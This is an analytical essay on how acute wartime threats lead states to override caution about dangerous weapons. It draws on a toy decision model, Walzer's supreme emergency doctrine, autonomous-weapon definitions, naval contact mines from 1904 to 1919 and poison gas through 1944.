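# How acute wartime threats override long-term caution about dangerous autonomous technologies

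## The choice between a present threat and a later danger

States at war, and the engineers who work for them, have at times adopted weapons they thought dangerous in the long run, usually because they feared an enemy. A government that expects defeat within a year gives little weight to an arms race or an accident that may come in twenty. Eight cases between 1904 and 2026 are relevant to this pattern: naval contact mines, poison gas, the atomic bomb, the Soviet Perimeter system for automatic nuclear retaliation, the treaty ban on landmines and the states that left it, autonomous drones in Ukraine, the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and the promises of AI developers to pause dangerous work. The last two show why the older cases matter now. Governments and AI developers have made safety commitments, which are public promises to limit, test, delay or stop a dangerous system,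 and a war between major powers would put those commitments under the same pressure.

An acute threat here means a danger that decision-makers expect to destroy or subjugate their state within months or a few years. A long-term danger is harm they expect to occur after the present war or to reach beyond its participants, such as an arms race, loss of control over a weapon, or lasting harm to civilians. An override happens when decision-makers adopt a technology, or drop a safeguard on it, because of an acute threat, even though they have said they believe the technology poses a long-term danger.

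A case must therefore meet three conditions. First, there must be a record, from the time of the decision or earlier, of a belief in the long-term danger. Regret in a memoir written decades later is weak evidence of what its author believed at the time. Second, the decision-makers must have perceived an acute threat, even if they were wrong. Third, they must have built or used the weapon, or removed a limit on it. Some of the eight cases fail one of these conditions and serve as contrasts. For example, an AI company that relaxes a promise because a commercial rival has moved ahead faces lost revenue rather than conquest, and a state can field a reckless weapon without anyone having recorded a concern about it.

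The same five questions apply to every case:

1. What was the threat, and how soon did decision-makers expect it to strike?
2. What long-term danger did they foresee?
3. Which argument carried the decision?
4. Which safeguards did they keep?
5. Did restraint come back afterwards?

Restraint here means a rule, promise or settled practice of not building or using a weapon, or of using it only within limits. It can return in law, in practice or in both. A habit of non-use that no treaty records is a stronger result than a treaty that armies ignore. The fourth question is included because an override can be partial. A government can adopt a weapon and still limit where soldiers use it and who may order its use.

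### The decision as arithmetic

A small calculation makes the structure of the choice visible. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose defeat would do a state 100 units of harm, and a long-term disaster would do it 1,000. A new weapon would cut the probability of defeat from 0.5 to 0.3, reducing the expected harm from defeat by 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. The disaster cannot happen if neither side adopts the weapon. Its probability is 0.04 if one side adopts and 0.05 if both do, so the first adopter creates most of the danger.

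If the rival abstains, adopting raises the expected harm of the disaster from 0 to 40, twice the gain of 20, so the state does better to abstain too. If the rival adopts, the expected harm is already 40, and a second adopter adds only 10. That is less than the gain, so the state does better to adopt as well.

When the threat is acute, the state's probability of defeat is 0.9 without the weapon and 0.4 with it. The gain from adopting the weapon is 50, which exceeds both the 40 and the 10, so the state does better by adopting it whatever the rival does. The table shows the state's total expected loss from defeat and disaster in each situation.

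| The state's choice | Moderate threat, rival abstains | Moderate threat, rival adopts | Acute threat, rival abstains | Acute threat, rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 50 | 90 | 90 | 130 |
| Adopt | 70 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

Under the moderate threat, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to adopt the weapon. If it gives this a probability of *q*, its expected net gain from adopting is 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* exceeds two thirds. An intelligence report that raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore reverses the decision, even though the weapon and its danger are unchanged. A false report can have the same effect, as the false belief in a German atomic bomb shows. Inspections and other ways of checking on a rival give each side grounds to lower *q*, which makes adoption less attractive.

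Under the acute threat, the state adopts whatever its rival does, so reassurance about the rival no longer helps. Its adoption can also change the rival's decision. Suppose the rival faces only the moderate odds, perhaps because it fears a different neighbour. While everyone else abstains, the rival's expected loss is lower if it abstains (50) than if it adopts (70). Once the desperate state adopts, the rival's expected loss is lower if it adopts (80) than if it abstains (90), so it adopts too. The desperate state's expected loss is then 90, the same as before anyone had the weapon, and the rival's has risen from 50 to 80, so neither is better off even though adopting was a sound choice for the desperate state considered alone.

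Leaders facing less desperate odds can also override caution by discounting the later disaster. If they count it at less than half its size because it will fall on their successors or on foreigners, its harm drops from 40 to below 20 in their calculation, and adoption is worthwhile even against a rival that abstains. The same logic applies on a smaller scale to dropping a safeguard, where leaders weigh the military effect it holds back against the extra risk.

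The model favours adoption by assuming that the weapon helps as much when the rival has it too. In most wars, the second adopter wins back part of the advantage. The model also takes the probabilities as given, although in practice people dispute them. Arguments for building first, such as that of the Ukrainian drone entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk, depend heavily on how grave the threat is and on what the enemy will do regardless.

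### Supreme emergency

Comparing expected costs does not settle whether some acts stay forbidden even when the comparison favours them. The best-known treatment of that problem in the ethics of war is the doctrine of supreme emergency, which the American political theorist Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer took the phrase from Winston Churchill. His theory rests on individual rights and forbids armies to target civilians except in a supreme emergency.

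A danger counts as a supreme emergency only if it is both imminent and grave. It is imminent if it is so close that leaders have no other way to meet it. For gravity, Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004) quotes Walzer's demand that the danger be "of an unusual and horrifying kind" and takes this to mean catastrophe on the scale of massacre. An ordinary defeat, in which a state loses territory and pays indemnities, does not qualify.

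Walzer was arguing against a looser idea, expressed in 1932 by the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who predicted that a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. Baldwin was talking about bombing treaties, but his prediction is close to the claim that acute threats override caution. Walzer replied that soldiers and statesmen say their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing, and that it matters a great deal what defeat would bring. He was also sceptical of Churchill, who invoked supreme emergency early in the war to justify mining the waters of neutral Norway, before British and German armies had fought a battle. In Walzer's judgment, Churchill wanted a quick victory and was breaking the rule at the outset rather than as a last resort.

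Walzer thought the British bombing of German cities did pass the test between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942. Orders of June 1940 still forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command told its crews to aim at the centre of a city, partly because their bombing was so inaccurate. A 1941 study found that only a third of the aircraft that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. France had fallen, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and the bombers were Britain's only means of striking Germany itself. Walzer did not claim to know that the raids would avert defeat. He called the decision a "wager" of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil, and he thought that leaders in that position had to take it. He still considered the killing a crime and held those who ordered it guilty.

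The excuse of supreme emergency no longer applied once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and Germany had suffered its first reverses. Churchill himself said in July 1942 that these events had opened other possibilities. The raids still grew heavier and went on until 1945, and by Walzer's account most of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed. This part of his argument bears most on restraint, because a practice that began under an acute threat acquired crews, factories and a rationale of its own, and continued after the threat ended. He went further on nuclear deterrence, writing that supreme emergency had become "a permanent condition".

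Override describes what decision-makers did, while Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency concerns what they may do, so an override can pass or fail his tests. The harms also differ, because the bombing killed identifiable people immediately and on purpose, whereas a weapon's long-term danger is a risk to people who may never be harmed. That makes adopting the weapon easier to defend on Walzer's terms, since his doctrine covers only intended killing. Neu rejects this limit in *The supreme emergency of war*, arguing that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to act in a way that they foresee will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. Neu's version fits weapons such as mines much better, because those who lay them generally foresee civilian deaths without seeking them.

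Bellamy argues that the supreme emergency doctrine is utilitarianism in disguise, because it lets the survival of a community outweigh rights that Walzer elsewhere treats as close to absolute. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (2011), replies that rejecting utilitarianism means rejecting the view that only consequences count, and that any sane ethics of war counts them for something. Lund, in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011), also defends Walzer's consistency and considers the exception tightly confined. These replies seem sufficient, since a rule can allow exceptions above a very high threshold and still be a rule.

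A harder problem is that the threshold can be stretched, since any leader can claim a supreme emergency. Bellamy points out that Serb leaders in the 1990s could have done so, however implausibly, because they had reason to fear massacre and expulsion if they lost. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether an enemy could invoke the doctrine too. Another critic, Stephen Nathanson, observes that many Americans would have found the term apt after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which fell far short of Walzer's standard. Walzer's wording adds to the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes, he conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life, although people have lived through foreign occupation and rebuilt much of what they lost.

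Primoratz answers by narrowing the exception to two dangers, the extermination of a people and its expulsion from its land. He accepts that Britain in 1940 may then not qualify, and would rather give up the example than widen the exception. He argues that slippery-slope warnings become less convincing as keeping the rule does more harm, because a people facing extermination has little reason to accept its fate so that others will not abuse the exception. This is persuasive for the extreme case, but it helps less with the more common one, in which a government expects subjugation, sincerely believes that this is as bad as extermination, and has nobody to correct it in time.

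Bellamy's historical objection is the most relevant to weapons. Walzer presents Britain's choice in 1940 as either bombing cities or risking defeat, and admits that the stark version is a thought experiment. Bellamy replies that the air force had itself narrowed the options over two decades. Its chief of staff was already recommending attacks on dense industrial centres in 1918, and Hugh Trenchard, who dominated the service between the wars, wanted it to defeat the enemy nation rather than the enemy army. In the early 1930s another officer, John Slessor, proposed attacks on supply lines, communications and headquarters, which would have required a different force. The campaign Britain chose did not cripple German production, which was more than three times as high in July 1944 as in February 1942. Ministers in 1940 did have to fight with the air force they had, as a defender of Walzer can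 say, but this moves part of the responsibility back to the peacetime years, when other weapons were still possible. The options available in an emergency are usually set beforehand, so anyone assessing a claim that there was no alternative should examine who ruled out the alternatives, and when.

Primoratz rejects the wager and demands very strong reasons to believe both that the forbidden means will work and that nothing else will. In the arithmetic above, he would not assign the weapon a gain of 50 on hope alone. The philosopher Brian Orend holds that leaders in a supreme emergency act wrongly but deserve an excuse, because they act from an animal fear of death. Primoratz objects that committees made the British decision and had time to compare options, and that a minister in such terror would have had to withdraw. The record of the bombing supports him.

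### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

The long-term danger particular to autonomous weapons is loss of control, and the terms used to describe these weapons cause much confusion. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition, which is nearly the same. It includes weapons that operators can stop, because the test is whether the weapon can proceed if nobody intervenes.

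A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This roughly matches having a "human in the loop", where a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last few hundred metres to its target. It leaves the human in the loop because a person chooses the target before the software takes over.

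The categories can be hard to apply in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a drone swarm sent to strike a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike. That requirement is a choice of design and procedure, which an army under pressure could reverse far faster than it could develop a new weapon. Outsiders would struggle to notice the change. After a 2021 United Nations report described attacks in Libya by Turkish Kargu-2 drones without a data link to their operators, analysts and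 the manufacturer disagreed about whether the drones had acted autonomously. A state that cannot observe how its rival uses such drones has little reason to assume a low *q* in the earlier calculation.

American policy restricts autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive has never required a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons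 Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that even the phrase was absent from the original 2012 version. In 2026 a White House memorandum that called for faster military use of AI ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

The directive excludes mines. A contact mine needs no human action once laid, but it sits at the edge of the definition because it explodes under any hull that strikes it and so hardly selects a target. As with an autonomous drone, nobody decides whom it kills after release, which is the feature that worries people most.

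## Naval contact mines, 1904 to 1919

Contact mines explode without a human decision at the moment of attack. They killed hundreds of civilians during and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, and in 1907 governments negotiated a treaty to limit the danger. In the First World War, several of the same governments mined the North Sea.

### How the mines worked and whom they killed

An operator on shore fires an observation mine electrically through connecting wires, so it poses little danger to peaceful shipping. Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, contrasts it with automatic contact mines, which explode when a heavy body such as a ship touches them. A moored contact mine floats at a set depth, held by a chain or cable attached to a heavy weight. An unanchored one drifts with the wind and current.

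A moored mine also drifts once its chain breaks. During the war, Russian and Japanese crews laid about 3,000 to 5,000 moored mines around Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in northern China, according to a memorandum enclosed with the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906). The chains corroded or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine rose to the surface, where a lookout could spot it in calm weather. If the chain broke near the seabed, its weight kept the mine hidden under water.

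In September 1905 an American squadron steamed safely past the Shantung Promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course hit a drifting mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed off China. Twelve sailed under neutral flags, and at least three sank in 1906, after the war had ended.

That list leaves out most small craft. China's delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1907 estimated that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians in fishing boats, junks and coasting vessels, many of which had sunk with everyone aboard. Two years after the war ended, China still had to equip coastal ships with gear for lifting and destroying mines. The estimate came from a government with a stake in the issue, but the delegate said the western world had not heard about these deaths in detail.

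The American government had already considered whether an acute threat could excuse such harm. In 1906, when the United States was at peace, France asked whether it would support an international agreement on drifting mines. The acting navy secretary, Truman Newberry, opposed a complete ban because mines were a cheap defence for a country with a long coastline, but he wanted to prohibit unanchored contact mines and moored ones that stayed live after breaking loose. He was unusually direct in rejecting acute threat as an excuse, even for a fleet that flees into a harbour and must mine the channel in haste to stop its pursuer. A belligerent, he wrote, "has no right to seek his own safety" by exposing neutrals to a danger they cannot guard against.

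### What Britain asked for and what it got

Britain presented the most restrictive draft at The Hague. Its naval delegate, Captain Ottley, warned that if the same mines had drifted near Dover or Gibraltar, where traffic was far heavier, the disasters would have drawn the attention of the whole civilised world. The table compares the six articles of the British draft with the final text of the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907).

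| British proposal | Final Convention |
|---|---|
| Ban all unanchored contact mines | Allows them if they become harmless within one hour of leaving their layer's control |
| Ban moored mines that stay live after breaking loose | Same ban, but no deadline for converting older mines |
| Ban the use of contact mines for a commercial blockade | Bans laying them off enemy coasts and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping |
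| Confine mines to the belligerents' territorial waters, or 10 miles off fortified naval ports | No limit on where belligerents may lay moored mines |
| Take precautions for neutral ships, and preferably use mines that become safe after a reasonable time | Requires "every possible precaution" and a best effort to make mines harmless within a limited time |
| Exchange mine positions after the war and clear one's own waters | Similar duties, and each state must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid |

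Britain's greatest loss was the proposal in the fourth row, to limit mine-laying to territorial waters. Opponents of the limit defended the interests of the weaker side in a naval war. Admiral Siegel of Germany argued that a blockaded country must lay mines near the blockading squadron, which might be 20 miles or more from land. Captain Castiglia of Italy defended unanchored mines because a weak ship running from a stronger one might have no other means of escape. The limit passed in committee by 15 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions, but the committee then dropped all articles that had not won an absolute majority, including this one. A Colombian proposal to allow moored mines only for defending one's own coast won 16 votes to 15 and failed for the same reason.

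The wording on commercial shipping was weak from the start. Germany objected that it depended on the minelayer's intention, which would be hard to establish. Higgins agreed, since a belligerent could escape the ban by claiming any other purpose. Germany and France reserved their position on that article when they ratified the convention, according to *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register. Siam and the Dominican Republic entered reservations on the one-hour rule. The Ottoman Empire refused any limit on how it defended the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus, and would not promise to convert its mines.

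Other clauses gave belligerents more freedom. Once they stopped watching over their mines, they had to announce the dangerous areas, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". Most important, under Article 7 the Convention applied only if every belligerent in a war had joined it. Italy, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire signed without ratifying, and Russia never signed. Because Russia was among the powers that went to war in August 1914, the Convention bound none of them.

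Britain voted for the text and immediately criticised it. Its delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, declared that neutrals' right to safe navigation should outweigh a belligerent's temporary right to fight on the high seas, and that the Convention's gaps made future disasters certain. *The Two Hague Conferences* reports that Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, replying for Germany, agreed that anyone who lays mines assumes a heavy responsibility towards neutrals, but warned against rules "whose strict observance may be rendered impossible by the force of circumstances". He thought that breaking such rules would weaken respect for law in general, and that the conscience of naval officers was a better guarantee. Both governments had thus acknowledged the danger on record seven years before the war. Neither linked it to the losing side's prospects of survival, although the plea for weak fleets came close.

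### The North Sea in 1914

Germany began laying mines in the first days of the war. The British cruiser HMS *Amphion* destroyed the minelayer *Königin Luise* while it was laying a line of contact mines across the North Sea, and then sank on the minefield. The American ambassador in London reported that on 11 August Admiralty officials gave an assurance that Britain would mine only the entrances to ports it wished to defend (Page, 1914, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*).

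A British memorandum of the same date, transcribed in *Papers relating to maritime danger zones*, was much less restrictive. In it, Britain claimed the liberty to adopt "similar measures in self defence" and admitted that they would increase the danger to shipping. According to a summary of the correspondence in volume 11 of the *American Journal of International Law*, the State Department replied that the reported German act disregarded Article 1 of the Convention, but that this gave Britain no reason to do the same.

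The Admiralty also kept appealing to the Convention. In a statement of 23 August, reprinted in *The Use of Submarine Mines*, it complained that German mines on the trade routes did not become harmless after a certain number of hours. The Convention set a fixed time only for unanchored mines, so the complaint went beyond the text if the mines were moored. Under Article 7, Germany had no treaty obligation in any case.

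British policy changed within two months. In early October the government authorised its own minefields in specified areas. The Spectator (1914) considered them lawful because they were limited in extent and left passages for merchant ships. On 2 November the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Page that Germany had used ships under neutral flags to mine the waters north of Ireland, in the path of transatlantic liners. Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area from 5 November and warned that ships entering it would face grave danger from mines. Hansard (1914) records the government's explanation that this was "the only possible means of protection".

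This decision rested on the arguments that the enemy had broken the rules first and that no other defence remained. The threat was to shipping, and the official statements did not predict Britain's defeat, so the case for an acute threat is weaker in 1914 than it became later. Some safeguards lapsed as the minefields grew. In December, Page reported, the government cited military exigencies in refusing to tell Washington where it had laid mines. The Convention allowed an exception for such exigencies, and Britain still told ships where to collect pilots for the Tyne and the Firth of Forth. Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands sent identical notes to the belligerents objecting to measures that harmed neutral commerce. The Evening Post's *In the North Sea* (1914) reports that the United States declined to join them.

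### The barrage of 1918

By 1917 German submarines were attacking the merchant ships that supplied Britain. *The North Sea Mine Barrage* (Cox, 2019) describes the Allies as increasingly desperate to stop them. The United States wanted to mine the gap of about 200 nautical miles between Orkney and Norway, through which submarines reached the Atlantic. A British admiral had suggested this in 1916, but the water was up to 900 feet deep and an effective barrier would have needed some 400,000 ordinary mines. The new American Mark 6 mine cut the estimate to 100,000 because each one covered a greater range of depths. It exploded if a steel hull touched the copper antenna that stretched above it.

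Most British commanders opposed the plan, although submarines threatened Britain far more than the United States. *The Northern Barrage and Other Mining Activities* (Martin, 2017) cites the historian William Still, who concluded that Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, agreed only to pacify the Americans. The senior American admiral in Europe, William Sims, also thought the barrage a waste of resources, but Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, persuaded President Wilson to overrule Sims. The dispute was mainly about cost and usefulness, and less about the risk to neutral ships. The United States thus pressed for the barrage even though it was in less danger than Britain, and without the strong evidence of effectiveness that Primoratz would demand.

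Between June and October 1918 the two navies laid 70,177 mines, 56,571 of them American, and kept them out of Norwegian territorial waters. The American design also had pressure switches meant to disarm a mine that broke loose and surfaced, as the Convention required of moored mines. The switches later proved unreliable, and some mines from the first operation washed ashore in Norway within a month.

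Estimates of what the barrage achieved vary:

| Source of the estimate | Submarines lost to the barrage |
|---|---|
| US Navy history, 1920 | 6 |
| German official figure | 2 |
| Robert Grant, historian | 6 or 7 |
| Cox, 2019 | 4 believed destroyed, 2 presumed lost, 2 possibly lost |

Even eight submarines would be under 4 per cent of the 217 that Germany lost to all causes in the war. However, the barrage operated for only a few months and still had gaps when the war ended. It may also have damaged the morale of German crews, although historians dispute this.

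### Clearing the mines

The antenna made the mines dangerous to remove because a steel minesweeper could set them off. American engineers solved this by sending a current through the hull so that it matched the electrical potential of the copper antenna. Pairs of ships then towed a serrated wire between them to cut the mooring cables, and crews shot at the mines that floated up. Mines still got tangled in the gear, and one explosion could trigger others up to a mile away. On 12 July 1919, the trawler *Richard Bulkeley* sank when a mine exploded in its gear, killing seven of its crew.

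The American operation involved 84 vessels and ended on 30 September. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Sweeping the Northern Barrage* counts 20,711 mines destroyed, 11 men dead and 23 ships damaged or destroyed. By any of the estimates above, the barrage had sunk fewer submarines than the number of Allied ships damaged or sunk in clearing it.

The total is only about 37 per cent of the mines the Americans had laid, so the same account is wrong to state that the force left no mines unexploded or unaccounted for. Martin (2017), in *The Northern Barrage*, explains that Rear Admiral Joseph Strauss, who commanded the operation, assumed the missing mines had already been destroyed. Many drifted ashore over the following years, and Cox thinks leftover mines probably sank several merchant ships in the 1920s. Satow had warned in 1907 of mines that endanger neutrals long after the fighting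 has moved on, and the North Sea now had the same problem as the China coast.

### Whether restraint returned

Sweeping removed some of the danger, and Article 5 of the Convention would have required it had the treaty applied. Sweeping did not limit the laying of mines in the next war.

The law barely changed. The parties had promised to reopen the question six months before the Convention's first seven-year term ended in January 1917, but by then most of the major parties were at war. The third peace conference, which might have addressed it, never met. The Convention's terms kept it in force unless parties withdrew, and Verdragenbank lists no withdrawals. Finland joined in 1922 and Ethiopia in 1935. The 1907 text is therefore still in force, including the clause that suspends it whenever one belligerent is not a party. States have never replaced it with a stricter treaty, although many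 agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines.

The legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the Convention has not strictly applied in any war since it was signed. It covers only automatic contact mines, which effectively excludes modern influence mines, which a passing ship can set off without touching them. The Mark 6 was already close to the boundary between the two types. The study nevertheless concludes that the Convention has shaped customary law, which can bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty. That is a real form of restraint, but there is little evidence of it in practice, because states have made little substantial use of naval mines since 1945 and the rules have seldom been tested. The treaty still does not limit where a belligerent may lay moored mines, the restriction Britain most wanted in 1907.

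## Poison gas, 1915 to the present

Governments tried to ban poison gas before any army had an effective gas weapon. At The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Like the mine convention of 1907, the declaration applied only in wars between its parties and stopped binding them if a non-party joined the war. Britain did not accede until August 1907 (UK government (1907)).

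In *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), the historian Ulf Schmidt identifies three gaps in the 1899 Hague declaration on gas projectiles. It did not cover irritants, gas released by means other than projectiles, or shells that scattered shrapnel as well as gas. The German army used the second gap in April 1915, when it released chlorine from steel cylinders and argued that this was lawful. Four days after the attack, the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, privately told the king that it perhaps did not break the declaration's literal terms. However, the 1899 rules on land warfare separately banned "poison or poisoned arms", and the German argument did not cover that ban.

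The legal argument may also have mattered less to the choice of cylinders than Schmidt suggests. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) reports that Fritz Haber, the chemist who proposed chlorine, would have preferred artillery shells but accepted cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition.

### Ypres and Haber's reasons

Haber directed a research institute in Berlin and had invented a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Germany's explosives depended on nitrates from Chile, which the British blockade threatened to cut off, and without his process the army would have run out of munitions in 1915. By then neither side could break through the other's trenches in the west. German leaders therefore had reason to fear a long war, but they did not expect to be conquered within months. In early 1915 they wanted gas mainly to end the deadlock.

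A sneezing powder had no useful effect in France, and a tear gas fired near Lodz in January 1915 barely evaporated in the cold. After these two irritants failed, Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, turned to lethal chemicals. Haber suggested chlorine because it is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. He called gas humane because he expected it to break the stalemate and shorten the war, sparing millions of men from artillery and machine guns. He also thought its main effect was psychological.

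Most senior officers, including Falkenhayn, were sceptical, and many openly detested the idea of using gas. The historian Simon Jones reports that two senior commanders objected on both moral and military grounds. General Berthold von Deimling, who commanded near Ypres in Belgium, supported the plan. In a 1930 publication he justified it by describing war as self-defence "that knows no rules", but this is weak evidence of what he thought in 1915.

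A few people warned Haber and the army that the Allies would soon retaliate with gas and that its use would spread along the whole front. The planners ignored them. Jones explains that the Germans believed the Allies made too few chemicals to respond. This belief made gas more attractive because, unlike the weapon in the earlier calculation, gas was worth more if only one side could use it.

Unfavourable wind forced German troops to call off seven attempts before they opened 5,730 cylinders on 22 April 1915, releasing 150 tons of chlorine along about 6 km of front. Friedrich and James put the losses at about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured. Allied propaganda claimed 5,000 dead, and recent work by Piet Chielens of the museum at Ypres suggests that total casualties were well below the usual estimates. The survivors fled, leaving a gap about four miles wide and 60 guns for the Germans to capture.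 The German high command had so little faith in the gas that it had not assembled enough reserves to advance through the gap. Haber complained afterwards that a full offensive would have won the war. Nobody can test that claim, but Germany could no longer surprise the Allies with gas.

### How fast the Allies followed

The French general Ferdinand Foch decided within hours to retaliate, and politicians left the matter to the army. Olivier Lepick, writing in Friedrich and colleagues, finds that the French government considered that the German attack had released it from its Hague obligations. In June it announced that no government could leave such methods unanswered without endangering its own troops. France had already used gas in August 1914, when its soldiers fired rifle grenades filled with an irritant, to little effect. Haber and a German parliamentary committee later cited those grenades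 to argue that France had broken the rules first.

Britain hesitated slightly longer. Its commander in France asked for gas within a day of the attack, but the war minister, Lord Kitchener, replied that he had to consult the government "before we fall to the level of the degraded Germans". At the end of September British forces released chlorine at Loos, where the wind turned and blew some of it back over their own men. They also fired gas from mortars, which Schmidt considers the first breach of the letter of the Hague rules. That month France fired shells filled with carbon tetrachloride, which proved too weak.

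In June 1915 the French government ordered shells containing hydrocyanic acid, a far deadlier poison, but held them back. Lepick notes that firing them would have clearly violated the 1899 declaration. This restraint lasted until February 1916, when the army used the shells at Verdun.

In 1917 Haber himself warned General Erich Ludendorff that introducing mustard gas, which blisters the skin and contaminates ground and equipment, made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before its enemies caught up. Germany used it that July but did not win in time. British chemists identified the substance within days, and France was producing it a year later. Haber was the weapon's main advocate, and his recorded warning was about Germany losing its lead during the war. He did not mention harm after it.

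The armies fired an estimated 66 million gas shells during the war. By the end, about half of Germany's artillery ammunition and a quarter of Britain's contained chemicals. Friedrich and James cite a count of about 90,000 soldiers killed by gas and 1.3 million injured. On those figures, roughly one gas casualty in fifteen died, and gas caused less than 1 per cent of military deaths. Gas greatly increased the suffering on both sides and gave neither a lasting advantage.

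### A ban on first use

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 prohibited Germany from making or importing poison gas. A broader ban agreed in Washington in 1922 never came into force. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. Germany, France, Italy, the Soviet Union and Britain had all ratified it by 1930, but the United States did not do so until 1975.

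The Protocol left states free to manufacture and store gas. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others also attached reservations that made it, in effect, a promise not to use gas first. They would be bound only towards other parties to the Protocol, and would no longer be bound towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies used gas first.

Such a promise gave governments a reason to keep gas ready. In 1920 an expert committee advised the British cabinet that a nation unprepared for gas warfare risked sudden disaster. The cabinet accepted the advice and kept the research station at Porton Down open. The committee thought that defensive research could not be separated from offensive research. Schmidt describes British policy between the wars as a balance between deterrence and disarmament.

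The promise did not protect countries that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas on a large scale in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, used gas in China from 1937, but Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* points out that it did not use gas against the Western powers. Neither Italy nor Japan faced conquest in these cases.

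### Britain's plan for the beaches, 1940

In the summer of 1940, Britain's leaders responded to an acute threat by planning to use gas first. France was collapsing, the British army had left much of its equipment at Dunkirk, and the government expected a German landing within weeks or months.

Winston Churchill told the cabinet in May that Britain should not hesitate to contaminate its own beaches if this brought an advantage. He argued that the country could do as it liked with its own territory, but the Protocol contains no such exception. The Independent's *Churchill's secret chemical war* describes a paper on gas in home defence that the head of the army, Sir John Dill, wrote on 15 June. Dill saw an opportunity to use gas while newly landed troops were crowded and confused. On 30 June Churchill wrote that there could be "no better points for application of mustard" than the beaches and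 the enemy's first footholds. Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas* mentions a draft order of 24 June for Northern Ireland that would have allowed the air force to use gas against Germans and any members of the Irish Republican Army who helped them.

On 28 September Churchill gave a stricter instruction: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". His minute is quoted in the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). By then the air force had distributed gas bombs and spray containers to its stations and trained crews to use them. Waiting for the enemy to begin was a military disadvantage, because crews could load bombs at once but needed time to fit the spray equipment.

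Churchill was writing there about retaliation against German civilians, so his words do not prove that he had given up the plan for the beaches. According to Military Wiki, General Alan Brooke, who took command of the anti-invasion forces that summer, later added a note to his diary that he "had every intention" of spraying mustard gas on the beaches.

Germany never landed, so nobody had to order the use of gas. The absence of gas warfare in 1940 is therefore poor evidence that the Protocol could withstand an acute threat, because the prime minister and the head of the army had both argued for breaking it, and the commander who would have faced the landing intended to do so. Schmidt takes a similar view of the whole war, arguing that the Allies would have begun chemical warfare if the military situation had required it.

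### Churchill's minute of July 1944

Four years later, on 6 July 1944, Churchill raised the question again in a memo asking the chiefs of staff to study gas attacks on Germany. German flying bombs had been hitting London since June, and the government expected larger rockets to follow. The Herald reports that Churchill wanted plans to "drench" the populations of 100 German cities with phosgene and mustard gas.

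Churchill would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed moral objections because everyone had used gas in the previous war, and wanted the matter "studied in cold blood by sensible people". He believed that Germany had refrained only because it feared retaliation. Since gas would hurt Germany more, he reasoned, Britain should consider using it.

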